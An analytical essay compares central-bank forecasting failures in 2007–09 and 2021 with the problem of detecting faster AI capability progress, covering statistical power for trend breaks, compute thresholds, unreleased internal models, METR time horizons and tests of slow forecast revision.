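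The opposite mismatch has also occurred. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Forecasters would have missed the 2024 break if they had tracked only loss, and could have missed the 2026 break if they had tracked only the capability indices.

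More loss data from several companies would help distinguish a backlog at one company from a faster pace everywhere. Kaplan has published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's. But OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that such disclosures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

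### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump or a new slope?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model scored 5.8 points above the trend of earlier Claude models on the company's own version of the capabilities index, which includes internal benchmarks. That gap equals about five months of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic calculated how much the slope had increased, and the result depended on where the new line began. Progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the line began with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, released in February. Both lines ended with Mythos Preview, and a single high point raises the slope of a short line more than that of a long one.

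The next release, Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and scored only one point above the old trend, which suggested a jump. But it was a smaller model than Mythos Preview, so comparing the two can't separate a change in pace from a change in size.

By autumn there were more models to compare. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph from METR's October assessment of Anthropic in several ways. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the data. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. Letting the slope change ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double.

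In the refits, the slope also depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos models, the recent slope is 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay thinks part of the gain comes from training the smaller models on Mythos output, a catch-up effect that would fade. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also lists pure noise as a possible explanation.

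*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation. The 2024 break in the industry's best scores was a break in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but did in late 2025, by about the same amount, a doubling. nostalgebraist asks why the later speed-up shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later at a second company. If so, each company sped up once, and there is no need to suppose AI has begun to accelerate its own development. A chart of the industry's best score can't show this, because it switches from one company's models to another's without marking the change.

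In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked beyond the benchmarks for signs of acceleration. Revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

The explanations predict different trends. If there was only a jump, new models should run parallel to the old trend at a higher level, which is already hard to reconcile with the slopes that dprkay and METR report for later models. If the cause was a late gain from reinforcement learning, the pace should double once and then hold steady. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep rising.

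### How many releases it takes

No published source appears to work out how many new models analysts need before they can tell a new slope from noise, but standard regression formulas give an estimate. Suppose *m* models define the old trend and *n* models follow the break, with one release every Δ years. Each score misses its trend by random noise with standard deviation σ. To allow for a jump, fit separate lines before and after. The standard error of the difference between their slopes is

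$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)} + \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

The change in slope has to be at least 2.8 times this standard error for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose eight models define an old trend of 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's, a new model is released every two months, and scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of two points. Epoch AI gives the leading models of late 2025 uncertainty ranges roughly three to eight points wide. A standard deviation of two points is consistent with the wide end of those ranges and leaves some room for real differences between models. If the slope doubles, it rises by 15 points a year. The smallest detectable change is 15.9 points a year with four new models and 11.8 with five, so detecting the doubling takes five releases, or about ten months.

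| Noise (standard deviation) | Slope rises by half | Slope doubles | Slope quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 releases | 3 | 2 |
| 2 points | 8 releases | 5 | 3 |
| 4 points | No number is enough | 8 | 4 |

The bottom-left entry is there because eight old models with that much noise make the estimate of the old slope too uncertain to be a reliable baseline, however many new models are added.

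The formula divides by zero when there is only one new model, so in April 2026 nobody could have distinguished a jump from a new slope using Mythos Preview's score alone, whatever it was. Assuming in advance that there was no jump helps only a little. With two points of noise, this assumption reduces the number of releases needed from five to four if the slope doubles, but the number stays at eight if the slope rises by half.

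These numbers are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows when the break happened. Someone who searches for the most convincing date will often find one in pure noise, so tests that allow for the search require stronger evidence, roughly three standard errors instead of two. The analyst then needs about six releases instead of five to detect a doubling, and about sixteen instead of eight to detect a 50% rise. Sixteen releases take more than two and a half years. The models must also be independent. dprkay suspects two of the unnamed models in METR's graph are early versions of public ones, and an early version adds little new information.

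By this estimate, a doubling in Anthropic's slope that began with Mythos Preview would start to become detectable around the end of 2026. Distinguishing a doubling from a 1.6-fold increase will take considerably longer. Ten months is a long delay if an alert threshold is meant to provide warning before a danger threshold is reached, because at the doubled pace the index would have risen by 25 points in that time.

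Reducing noise can help more than waiting for more releases. If noise falls from four points to two, a 50% rise becomes detectable in eight releases, whereas at four points no number of releases would have been enough. Running more benchmarks on every model would reduce noise, and so would retesting old models under the same conditions as new ones, which also makes the baseline more reliable. Neither removes the variation caused by real differences between models, such as the gap in size between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. To account for those differences, the analyst has to compare models of similar size, which leaves fewer models to count.

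## Why plentiful data still left blind spots

Analysts looking for a break in AI progress have only a few new models a year to study. Fed staff had monthly prices for more than 200 categories of consumer spending, plus surveys of factories and employers, and still expected mild inflation in 2021. New York Fed economists also had plenty of data but missed the recession of 2007–09. In both cases much of the relevant information existed, but the forecasters' models didn't include it or the forecasters had a reason to discount it. Any parallel with AI monitoring is again an inference.

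### Unemployment and vacancies

Fed staff usually used the unemployment gap in their Phillips curve to measure how hard it was to hire. They could also have used vacancies per unemployed worker. Before the pandemic, the two measures moved together so closely that forecasters could not tell from past data which one mattered for inflation.

Suppose inflation depends on two such measures, *a* and *b*:

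$$\text{effect on inflation} = \beta_a\, a + \beta_b\, b$$

If *a* and *b* were equal in every past year, economists could estimate only the sum of their coefficients. Suppose that sum is 0.2. Giving all the weight to *a*, all to *b*, or half to each fits the past equally well, and the forecasts are the same as long as the two measures stay equal. If *a* then stands at 1 and *b* at 4, the predicted effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on the weights. Real measures are never identical, but a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1/(1−*r*²). At a correlation of 0.95, economists need about ten times as many observations to get the same precision as with uncorrelated measures.

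The two measures of labour market tightness began to give different signals in late 2021. In that October's forecast, neither yet indicated a hot labour market. By January 2022, vacancies per unemployed worker were well above their pre-pandemic level and rising, while unemployment, at 3.9%, was still above its pre-pandemic low of 3.5%. Peneva and colleagues suggest that when a labour market is already very tight, further tightening may raise vacancies more than it lowers unemployment.

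They also replaced the unemployment gap with the vacancy ratio in the staff's Phillips curve to test whether this would have fixed the forecast. The change raised predicted inflation by 0.15 percentage points for 2021 and 0.45 for 2022. Core inflation in 2021 was 2.4 points above the staff's March forecast, so the better measure would have removed about a sixteenth of that error.

This test may understate the ratio's value, because it kept an equation estimated on data from 1988–2019, when inflation barely responded to the labour market. Benigno and Eggertsson (2024), whose curve steepens when workers are scarce, attribute much more of the inflation to the tight labour market, though their estimate may partly reflect other shortages. In early 2021 the staff had some evidence, mainly from metropolitan areas, that the curve steepens when the economy is extremely tight. That evidence suggested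 a moderate effect, so switching to the ratio would probably have added little to their forecast even if they had taken the steepening into account.

### Training compute and capability

For years, the most capable AI models were usually the ones trained with the most compute, so lawmakers who wanted to regulate capable models could count training operations instead of measuring capability directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026.

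Those disclosures show compute and capability diverging, since most of the year's Claude models fell below 10²⁶. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and other later training. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations and several Opus models used less. If so, the laws cover Anthropic's strongest models but not the next tier. backslashN thought the news was very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

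Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect his company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the agents involved in the break-in were OpenAI's and McCandlish says Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures.

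A lower threshold buys time. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year, a threshold ten times lower keeps covering that capability for an extra

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

With a threefold improvement each year (an illustrative figure), that is 2.1 years. The threshold would then need to be lowered again, and each cut would cover more models that pose little danger.

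Pretraining loss is also an unreliable proxy for capability. According to 机器之心's account of the charts, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capabilities index (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

Compute may still be informative when measured across a whole company. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A regulator could count all the compute a developer uses for research instead of the operations in one training run. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence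 explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small training run and four times in a large one. If developers adopt such techniques while their training runs are growing, a regulator can't tell from the record how much of the gain came from compute and how much from algorithms.

The parallel with the labour market is imperfect. Economists who stopped relying on unemployment as an indicator could use a vacancy figure that the government already published every month, but a regulator who stops relying on compute has to choose among capability measures that experts dispute.

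### Price jumps that looked like one-offs

Fed staff got their first surprise in April 2021, when the March price data arrived. Part of the surprise was an enormous jump in what banks charge for checking accounts, which the staff ignored. Hotels, car rentals, furniture and appliances had also become more expensive, so the staff slightly raised their forecast for the next few months. The readings for April to June then came in far higher, and three-month core inflation rose from an annual rate of 3.1% in March to nearly 6.7% in June.

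Cars and travel accounted for more than 70% of that acceleration, and the staff had a good explanation for each. A worldwide shortage of computer chips was limiting car production, and travel prices were recovering from their pandemic lows. The staff expected core inflation to end the year at 3.1%. For three months the data seemed to support this forecast, as average monthly inflation fell from about 0.55% to 0.25%, and used cars and flights got cheaper. Monthly inflation then rebounded to about 0.45%, and by December the staff were describing inflation in a briefing as "high, broad, and stubborn".

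The explanations were mostly right about the individual prices. The mistake was assuming that such price changes would soon fade and tend to cancel out. That holds when the causes are unrelated. Independent shocks of typical size *s* to 25 prices add up to about 5*s*, but if one cause pushes all 25 the same way, they add up to 25*s*. In 2021 strong demand for goods met disrupted supply in many markets at once, so when one price steadied, another rose sharply.

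Checking the reason for dismissing each odd reading is a better safeguard than refusing to dismiss any, because before the pandemic, months of high inflation usually did come from a few categories and pass. The staff's explanation of car prices implied that production would recover as chips became available, but they persistently overpredicted car production. They could see those errors before inflation broadened, and the errors were a sign that the explanation was too optimistic about timing.

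A surprising AI result raises the same question, but researchers can often repeat the test, whereas Fed staff could not rerun April 2021 to see whether used-car prices would jump again. METR gave several models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements.

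Retesting rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether a result extends to other tasks. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a budget version of the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Unexpected gains on several unrelated tests would be better evidence of a general improvement, much as rises in unrelated prices suggest a common cause.

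### Rents, ports and computer chips

Before the pandemic, Fed staff used detailed price data mainly to forecast the next few months. For longer horizons, they forecast total inflation from a few broad influences such as unemployment and import prices. This approach hid developments in particular sectors that took a long time to affect total inflation.

Rents are the best example. The official index covers what all tenants pay, and most are partway through a lease, so the index lags behind rents on new leases. If every lease lasts a year and renewals are spread evenly, a 12% jump in market rents raises the average rent by only one percentage point a month for a year. During the pandemic, growth in market rents for single-family homes began to pick up in early 2021 and peaked in early 2022. Housing inflation in the official index peaked in early 2023.

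The staff began to put more weight on a model of market rents in March 2022, about a year after the acceleration started. In that round they raised their forecast of core inflation in 2022 by one percentage point, to 3.8%, though import prices and the war in Ukraine also contributed to the revision. Paying attention to rents earlier would have helped, because the staff could have learned about the delay from how leases work, without having seen a past surge in inflation.

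Data on supply bottlenecks were harder to use. The staff watched freight costs, queues of ships, delivery times and lists of scarce goods, and had written about shortages of steel and lumber as early as June 2021. But they had no comparable period to estimate from when judging how much inflation a queue of ships would cause, and they also had to predict how long the queue would last. Some evidence was also ambiguous. Retailers' profit margins can rise because goods are scarce, which should be temporary, or because wages and other costs have gone up, which may last.

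### Indices dominated by code and mathematics

A single capability score can hide differences between skills in the same way. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. METR (2026) reports in a note on their limitations that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

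METR's November update added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker on those that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

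Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These results suggest that the headline scores overstate what AI can do in many jobs. For warning of danger, the more serious problem is that a narrow skill can improve without moving the total much. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten benchmarks, eight of them in coding and mathematics and one in laboratory biology. A rise from 20% to 60% on the biology test raises the index by four points. So does a gain of five points on each of the coding and mathematics tests, which might be an ordinary quarter's progress. Real indices use more complicated statistics, but a single benchmark still has limited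 influence. Monitoring whether AI could help with biological weapons therefore requires looking at the biology results separately.

### The New York Fed and the Great Recession

In October 2007, economists at the New York Fed forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. Forecast errors since 1986 implied a 70% chance that growth would fall between 1.3% and 3.9%. By 2011, the official estimate of 2008 growth was −3.3%. The economists' April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, equivalent to more than six million people. Past errors had implied a 70% chance that the forecast would be within 0.7 points of the actual rate.

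In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (2011), Simon Potter, one of the bank's economists, attributed the missed forecast to three main failures.

The staff had studied whether houses were overpriced and found no convincing evidence, so they played down the risk of a large fall. Potter thinks the bar should have been "much lower than convincing evidence". A steep fall in house prices would do so much damage that it was worth preparing for even if its probability was modest.

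They also did little analysis of new, fast-growing kinds of mortgage finance. They assumed that markets were efficient, which made them less alert to the risks. A detailed staff report on the bad incentives in subprime lending appeared in March 2008, when the crisis was well under way.

Finally, the staff gave too little weight to how financial trouble and a weak economy make each other worse. Losses lead banks to lend less, which hurts firms and households, whose defaults then cause further losses. From mid-2007 the staff understood the risk of a financial crisis well, but they did not fully connect it to output and jobs until 2008.

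Potter considered complacency after two calm decades a bigger failure than any of these. In a later interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability, he also described an organisational problem. The New York Fed had once spread its research economists across departments, including bank supervision, but in the mid-1990s it gathered them into one group. Potter said the researchers then didn't work with the supervisors as productively as they could have. What the bank examiners learned didn't sufficiently inform the New York Fed's economic forecast.

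### Models that only their developers can see

Public AI monitoring has a missing sector of its own, made up of models that developers use internally before release or never release. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public. Anthropic's charts, as 机器之心 reports them, give an unusual glimpse of what this leaves out:

| Claude model | Status | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capabilities index |
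|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 model | Internal | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 model | Internal | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 model | Internal | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Public | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Public | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, but it already had a stronger model in September. Its internal model from November scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is two and a half to three months of progress at the recent pace of 27 to 35 points a year. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. That model has a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its capability score isn't public.

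Outside evaluations and company reports narrow the gap only after a delay. METR made its observations of Mythos 5.2 by September 23 and published them on November 9. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to July 15, a lag that thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers long at the current pace. Anthropic's report also revealed that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, a jump that nobody relying on public models could have seen.

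Internal models, like finance in 2007, matter because they can feed back into the process forecasters are trying to predict. According to 机器之心, the strongest model in the table is the most capable one Anthropic has deployed internally, and the company's staff can use it to build the next one. The New York Fed had bank supervisors on its own staff but overlooked much of what it could have learned from them. Outside AI analysts know that internal models exist but can't examine them without the developer's permission.

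### Revised figures and missing answers

Some of the data forecasters did use were wrong. In October 2021, official figures showed that job growth had slowed markedly, which made the American labour market look weaker than it was. Later revisions removed much of the slowdown. The first estimates of growth in 2008 were only mildly negative, and Potter noted that his colleagues' forecast would have looked more accurate against those estimates than against the revised figure.

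Britain's official unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey. By autumn 2023, fewer than one in five of the households approached were taking part, and that October the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual estimates. This came too late to explain why the Bank of England missed the inflation peak, but it made the labour market harder to assess while the Bank was judging how long wage growth would last.

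A larger survey doesn't solve this if the people who answer differ from those who don't. With a response rate *r*, the error from missing answers is

$$(1-r)\,(\bar y_{\text{responders}} - \bar y_{\text{non-responders}})$$

If 80% of households don't reply to a survey, and unemployment is 4% among those that do and 5% among those that don't, the survey gives a rate of 4% when the true rate is 4.8%. Contacting ten times as many households gives the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Statisticians can reweight the replies by age or region, but this helps only if those traits account for the difference in unemployment between the two groups.

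AI results have a similar bias, because researchers choose which models to test and developers choose which results to publish. METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, and as of mid-2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Reports of AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems are also biased towards successes, as METR observes in its speedrun note, so more of them wouldn't show how often AI fails.

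### The top of METR's range

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's earlier error bars spanned roughly a factor of two each way, or eight months at the same rate.

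METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR had few that were long enough. Suppose the set contained five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completed four of them. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. Running the same five tasks again would improve the estimate for those tasks but reveal little about others of that length.

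The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes METR's view that, despite the ceiling, its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best ones publicly known. But the tasks could no longer support precise comparisons or an extrapolation of the trend, so a doubling of the pace of progress might have gone unnoticed.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the range of task lengths in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that, by METR's estimate, the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. METR paid people to complete most of the original tasks, but this becomes expensive when a task takes weeks. The more METR relies on estimated lengths instead, the less certain the scale becomes at the end where the newest models fall.

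METR has also tried measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent at improving a piece of software. Agents tend to make cheap early gains and then stall, while people keep finding improvements. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, and that agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. This measure will also stop working once agents are better value than people at any budget.

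### Would more data have helped?

The New York Fed's economists needed little new data in 2008. *Models only get you so far*, a 2019 speech by Potter, refers to the "numerous signals that were available" before 2008. The staff's estimates did not give more than a 15% chance to a recession as deep as the one under way until November 2008. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on one of the bank's advisory panels, pointed out that American share prices had fallen as far as share prices had in countries that suffered depressions. Taking this into account raised the chance to about 50%. Barro used publicly available share prices but compared them with a much wider range of countries and disasters.

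Adding share prices to a model estimated on recent American data might have achieved little. In a reply to a reader, Potter wrote that large financial shocks had occurred during the calm decades but had no visible effect on output and jobs. A model fitted to those years would have implied that such shocks were mostly harmless. Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, set out to measure how far those years made the recession look nearly impossible. A longer history would have been more useful for judging the risk of such a recession than extra detail about the recent past.

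AI analysts can't draw on a longer history, because none exists, but they would benefit from facts that developers already hold. Nesov had estimated from prices and chip counts that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's one-sentence disclosure suggested that the true figure was probably less than a third of that, and Nesov had to rethink several assumptions about how the company trains and runs its models. Regular capability scores for internal models would replace guesses about how far the public record lags behind them, but they would not show which score makes a serious attack possible. Economists had the same difficulty with queues of ships, which they could count long before they knew how much inflation the queues would cause.

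## Why forecasts were revised too slowly

During 2021, Fed staff repeatedly raised their forecast of that year's core inflation, but every version was too low. Forecasters can't foresee every event, but when their errors are repeatedly in the same direction, their earlier revisions may have been too small. Economists have a statistical test for revisions that are too small, and it also works on forecasts about AI.

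### The Fed staff's forecasts for 2021

| Forecast made | Core inflation in 2021 | Revision | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.2% | | 2.4 points |
| July 2021 | 3.1% | +0.9 | 1.5 points |
| October 2021 | 4.0% | +0.9 | 0.6 points |
| January 2022 (measured) | 4.6% | +0.6 | |

The forecasts come from Peneva and colleagues. The July figure covers the 12 months to December, while the others compare fourth quarters. In the January data the two measures differed by 0.2 points. The staff also made forecasts between these dates.

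In March the staff already expected a boom. They forecast economic growth of 6.5% in 2021, which was too high, and unemployment below 3% by the end of 2022. But they expected the boom to add only modestly to inflation. They had very little experience of such a tight economy, and they thought imports would meet an unusually large share of demand and that shortages would be brief and limited. The latest 12-month inflation rate was only 1.5%, and they expected inflation to stay around 2% through 2023.

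By July the staff put the 12-month rate at 3.5%. They blamed the chip shortage, the rebound in travel, and a February freeze in Texas that had disrupted plastics production, and expected these effects to pass. But a return to normal inflation would not have been enough to meet their July forecast of 3.1% for the year. Their figures imply that core prices had already risen by about 2.4% since December, so prices could rise by only about 0.1% a month from then on, less than the 0.17% a month that 2% annual inflation allows. The forecast therefore required some of the spring's price increases to reverse, and the staff did assume at the time that shortages would have no lasting effect on the price level.

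Core price growth then slowed to about 0.25% a month from July to September. The staff took this as support for the slowdown they had forecast, but the July forecast needed a much bigger one. By September, prices had risen by about 3.2% since December, more than that forecast allowed for the whole year.

The staff also had a reason to distrust the low readings. They attributed part of the lull to the Delta variant of the coronavirus, which had slowed the recovery over the summer. Cases had peaked in early September, and if the staff were right, that part of the lull would end as the wave passed.

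In October they raised the forecast to 4.0% because ports were congested, housing inflation was picking up and workers had not returned as expected. They still thought the worst was over, and expected shortages to stop adding to inflation by mid-2022 and their easing to lower it slightly after that. The consumer price figures published in mid-November showed that the lull in inflation had ended.

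Policymakers similarly raised their own projections to account for inflation that had already happened, but kept expecting it to fade the following year. Levy (2023), in *The Fed*, shows that between March and December 2021 they raised their median projection of total inflation in 2021 from 2.4% to 5.3%, but their projection for 2022 only from 2.0% to 2.6%.

### Testing whether revisions are predictable

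An efficient forecast uses all the information available at the time. If forecasters know that one upward revision usually leads to another, they should make both at once. After that, only news can change the forecast, so nobody should be able to predict the next revision from earlier ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of the 51 tests.

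Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) proposed a related test, which compares each forecast error with the revision that came just before it. Let *y* be the outcome, *F*ₜ the current forecast and *F*ₜ₋₁ the previous forecast of the same outcome:

$$y - F_t = c + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + u_t$$

Here *c* is a constant and *u*ₜ is the unpredictable part of the error. For an efficient forecast, β is zero. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the last revision, so the revisions were too small. If β is negative, forecasters overreacted.

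To see what the size of β means, suppose a forecaster moves only a share *k* of the way from the old forecast to the efficient one. Then

$$\beta = \frac{1-k}{k}$$

A forecaster who always goes halfway has a β of 1, and each revision should have been twice as large.

The Fed staff's forecasts give only two observations. The July revision of 0.9 points preceded an error of 1.5, and the October revision of 0.9 preceded an error of 0.6. Because the two revisions are the same size, they can't determine a slope unless *c* is set to zero. β is then about 1.2, as if the staff had made a little less than half the needed revision each time. But two observations of the same year's inflation are very weak evidence. Even if the measured figure is counted as a third revision, all three would go in the same direction by chance one time in four, if each were independent and equally likely to go up or down.

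The policymakers' projections show a longer run of upward revisions. Their median for total inflation in 2022 was revised nine times, always upward, from 1.8% in September 2020 to 5.6% in December 2022. If revisions were independent and equally likely to go up or down, all nine would go in the same direction only once in 256 times. However, this is weaker evidence of slow revision than it appears, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine was new information that explains part of the later increases, and economists are studying this episode because the forecasts went badly.

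An efficient forecaster can also revise upwards several times in a row. Suppose someone expects an underlying rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of one point, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of two points. If the first reading is 5%, the best estimate moves only a fifth of the way, to 2.6%. If the next two readings are also 5%, it rises to 3.0% and then 3.3%. In other episodes, the first reading would be a fluke and the estimate would come back down. The test therefore needs many episodes, including false alarms.

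Even with enough data, a positive β has several possible explanations. The average of many forecasts can look slow to adjust even if each forecaster is efficient, because forecasters have different information. In a Boston Fed paper, Fuhrer examined individual responses to surveys of professional forecasters and consumers, and found that individuals underreact too. Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, objects that the regression assumes people never change how they forecast. The Fed staff changed their methods repeatedly in 2021 and 2022, so a single β for the whole period would combine the effects of different methods.

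Finding a predictable error doesn't guarantee a much better forecast. Arai (2014) used an efficiency test to correct earlier Fed staff forecasts, then checked the results on data not used in the correction. Forecasts of two inflation measures improved modestly, but forecasts of other variables did not.

Such a correction would have improved the 2021 forecasts. Assuming a β of 1 means adding the latest revision again, which would have given 4.0% in July and 4.9% in October. Both are closer to 4.6% than the staff's own forecasts. But in 2023 and 2024 the staff's errors were smaller and offset one another, so the same rule would probably have made those forecasts worse.

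### Incrementalism and stale judgements

Bernanke concluded that the Bank of England's process sometimes suffered from incrementalism, the habit of building each forecast by making small adjustments to the last one. David Stockton had made the same criticism in his 2012 review of the Bank's forecasting. Forecasters who start from the previous forecast can easily update it for new data, but they find it hard to question its whole account of the economy.

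Human judgement can hide a model's errors. Suppose a model keeps predicting wage growth that is too low, and staff add half a point to it every quarter. The published forecast may look reasonable, but having to make the same correction every time is evidence that the model is wrong. If nobody revisits the reason for the half point, staff will keep adding it after conditions have changed. Bernanke recommends that staff and policymakers regularly examine such judgements, along with the models behind large errors, and consider replacing an assumption outright. Some interviewees told him that the Bank's staff had once held "forecast challenge" meetings to air alternative views.

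Bernanke also suggests using forecast errors to test for groupthink. If most errors come from unpredictable events, such as a jump in world energy prices, groupthink is probably not to blame. If they come from a persistent failure to correct models or judgements, the Bank may need to listen to more dissenting views. The Bank's record on this test is mixed, since energy prices explain about half of its error at the inflation peak but little of its later errors. The test also can't show whether any groupthink was specific to the Bank, since outside forecasters made nearly identical errors.

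Levy offers a more political explanation for the Fed's slow revisions. Policymakers may have avoided projecting high inflation for fear of raising the public's expectations, and the presidents of regional Fed banks may have stayed close to the consensus to protect their influence. Inflation in 2022 was roughly double the highest projection any policymaker submitted in September 2021.

These motives may have mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation. The staff's forecast was confidential, so it could not have alarmed the public, yet it rose about as slowly as the policymakers' projections. A shared belief that the shocks would fade explains why both rose slowly. However, Levy also says that the Fed's governors tend to stay close to the staff forecast, so the two records aren't independent.

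There are good reasons to revise forecasts gradually. Most surprising data are partly noise, and a central bank that rebuilt its forecast every month would confuse everyone who relied on it. Bernanke himself says that a forecast that adjusts gradually is "sensible more often than not". The efficiency test is compatible with gradual revision, because small revisions pass it as long as they are not predictable. The forecaster who moved a fifth of the way after one reading of 5% was right to do so.

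### The record of AI forecasters

Several AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute now have known outcomes. The tournament asked participants, among other things, how well the best models would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). These are the average probabilities that participants gave to what then happened:

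| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. So the AI errors don't reflect a general habit of expecting too little change.

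Experts made a more worrying error about biological risk. In a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that in early 2025 AI had crossed a critical threshold that most experts had not expected it to reach until 2030. A five-year error about a dangerous capability could leave a government with no safeguards ready.

All of these are errors in single forecasts. Judging revisions requires asking the same question more than once, which the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do with a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, compares answers given nine months apart on how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale that runs to 10 and rates electricity as an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from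 7.50 to 7.89. Answers rose by more than a point for 15% of individuals and fell by more than a point for 11%. One revision is too few to test whether the panel revises its forecasts too slowly.

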